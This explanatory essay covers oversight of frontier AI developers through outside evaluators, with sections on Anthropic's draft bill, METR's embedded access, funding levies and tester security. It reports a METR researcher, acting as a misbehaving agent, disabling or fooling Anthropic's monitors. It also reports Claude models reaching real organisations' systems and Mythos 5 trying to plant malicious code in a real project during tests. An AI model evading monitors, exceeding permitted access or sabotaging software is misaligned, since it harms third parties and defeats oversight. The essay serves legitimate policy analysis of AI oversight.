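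States might not be able to fill the gap. The draft would override their rules on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. After criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the text to make clear that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accepts that this would be an improvement but still finds the bill unacceptable.

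Licensing testers carries risks. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a demanding licence might leave only one or two. Officials could also refuse a licence to a tester whose findings embarrassed them or a company they favoured. Bullock similarly argues that a president who disliked a particular developer could abuse the FRONTIER Act's stronger powers. An independent licensing board would reduce the danger of abuse if it had to give reasons for its decisions and applicants could appeal to a court.

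The draft's duty to report risks is also narrow. An evaluator would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. METR probably would not have had to notify the department after its October review, because it found weak evidence and inadequate monitoring but judged the immediate risk to be low.

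### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The company acted without waiting for its rivals, although thezvi notes that it will take the other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. By mid-October six METR staff had Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessors.

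According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the new terms, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they conceal. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Evaluators at the lowest of the three access levels, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

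An evaluator working inside a company can test systems directly instead of relying on documents. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did.

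Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and the banks can't make them leave. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Six evaluators are few for a company with about 5,300 employees.

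Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties this close to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

Despite these ties, METR has published criticism of Anthropic, including the October review. That record is reassuring, although readers can't know what METR might have written without the ties. A law could preserve the benefits of working inside a company while making the access harder to withdraw. Without one, the arrangement depends on the company's promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists six companies that have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, but the companies' mixed record on earlier voluntary commitments is a reason for caution.

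Evaluators also need to talk to staff without a manager listening. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, but these would be of little use if a developer could later punish employees for speaking openly. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators, so the law might not protect an employee who gave METR the same information.

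Legislators could extend the protection to approved evaluators. It should cover honest mistakes about what is confidential, but not the sale of secrets to a competitor. The law could require an employer to state its reason for a dismissal in writing and show the evidence to an independent adjudicator. In a case like OpenAI's, the adjudicator could examine confidential messages that neither side could publish.

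### The levy, and who chooses the tester

Suppose a shared evaluation facility costs 100 a year and is worth 30 to each of five companies, because it saves them from building their own. Together they gain 150, but none will pay 100 to gain 30. A compulsory levy of 20 on each company would cover the cost and leave each 10 better off.

The companies might fund the facility voluntarily. Suppose it costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of five companies. If four shared the cost, each would pay 25 and come out 5 ahead, but the fifth would gain 30 for nothing, so each would prefer to be the fifth. If two stayed out, the other three would have to pay more than 33 each for something worth 30, and the facility would close. Some developers did pool money voluntarily in 2023, when four of them and several charitable donors started an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, a tiny sum compared with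 what those developers spend on compute.

The government need not charge every company the same levy. If it charged according to revenue and one company earned half of the total, that company would pay 50 for a benefit of 30. It would probably lobby against the levy, although the five companies together would still gain 50. Charging it more may be fair if its models also create more risk for the public, whose benefit from testing is not included in the companies' combined benefit of 150.

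Whoever sets the levy can use it to influence the tests. If the five companies voted on it every year, three of them could cut it after a critical report, even though the facility had already bought equipment and hired staff. A minister could do the same to protect a favoured company. The legislature could instead fix the levy formula for five years and let an independent board propose any change in public.

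The United States already has a similar system for company auditors. Public companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. The SEC, the markets regulator, approves the board's budget and appoints its members. The auditors therefore don't control the inspectors' pay, but the board's independence still depends on the SEC's.

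A levy alone doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient tester. Anthropic's draft bill would ban payments tied to the result, but an evaluator also wants next year's contract. If the contract brings in a surplus of 2 a year and δ is 0.9, an evaluator that offends its client stands to lose future business worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18. The prospect of future business keeps a supplier honest in section two, but it may discourage an evaluator from reporting what it finds.

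The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

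An AI levy could support the same arrangement. A board would choose evaluators at random from those qualified for a given test, such as one on biological weapons, and replace them every few years. The developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but couldn't pick its own. The board should include people from outside both industry and government, because otherwise whoever appointed it could capture every evaluator at once.

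### Leaked secrets and mistaken testers

An evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in one year. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

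Having evaluators work on the developer's devices, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, makes leaks less likely. It might also let the developer see what the evaluators are looking for and whom they contact. The two sides could agree that a separate security team will keep the activity logs and open them only when it suspects a leak. Evaluators could also keep each developer's secrets in a separate system, with different staff, so a single theft would not expose them all.

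Testers can cause harm themselves. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute.

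Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth one. Preparing to share material with METR, an outside organisation, led the company to the records it had overlooked. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

A second tester can also catch the first one's mistakes, if they don't both make the same ones. If two testers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent. If half of each tester's misses come from a flaw in a test that both use, the chance rises to about 11 per cent. The board should therefore pay for some tests that different people have designed from scratch, even though sharing one would be cheaper.

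The first tester will sometimes raise a false alarm. If it reports a danger and a second tester finds none, the developer could keep the model within the company for two weeks while a third group examines both testers' records. If the first report describes an attack already under way, the developer should stop the affected system at once and settle the disagreement afterwards.
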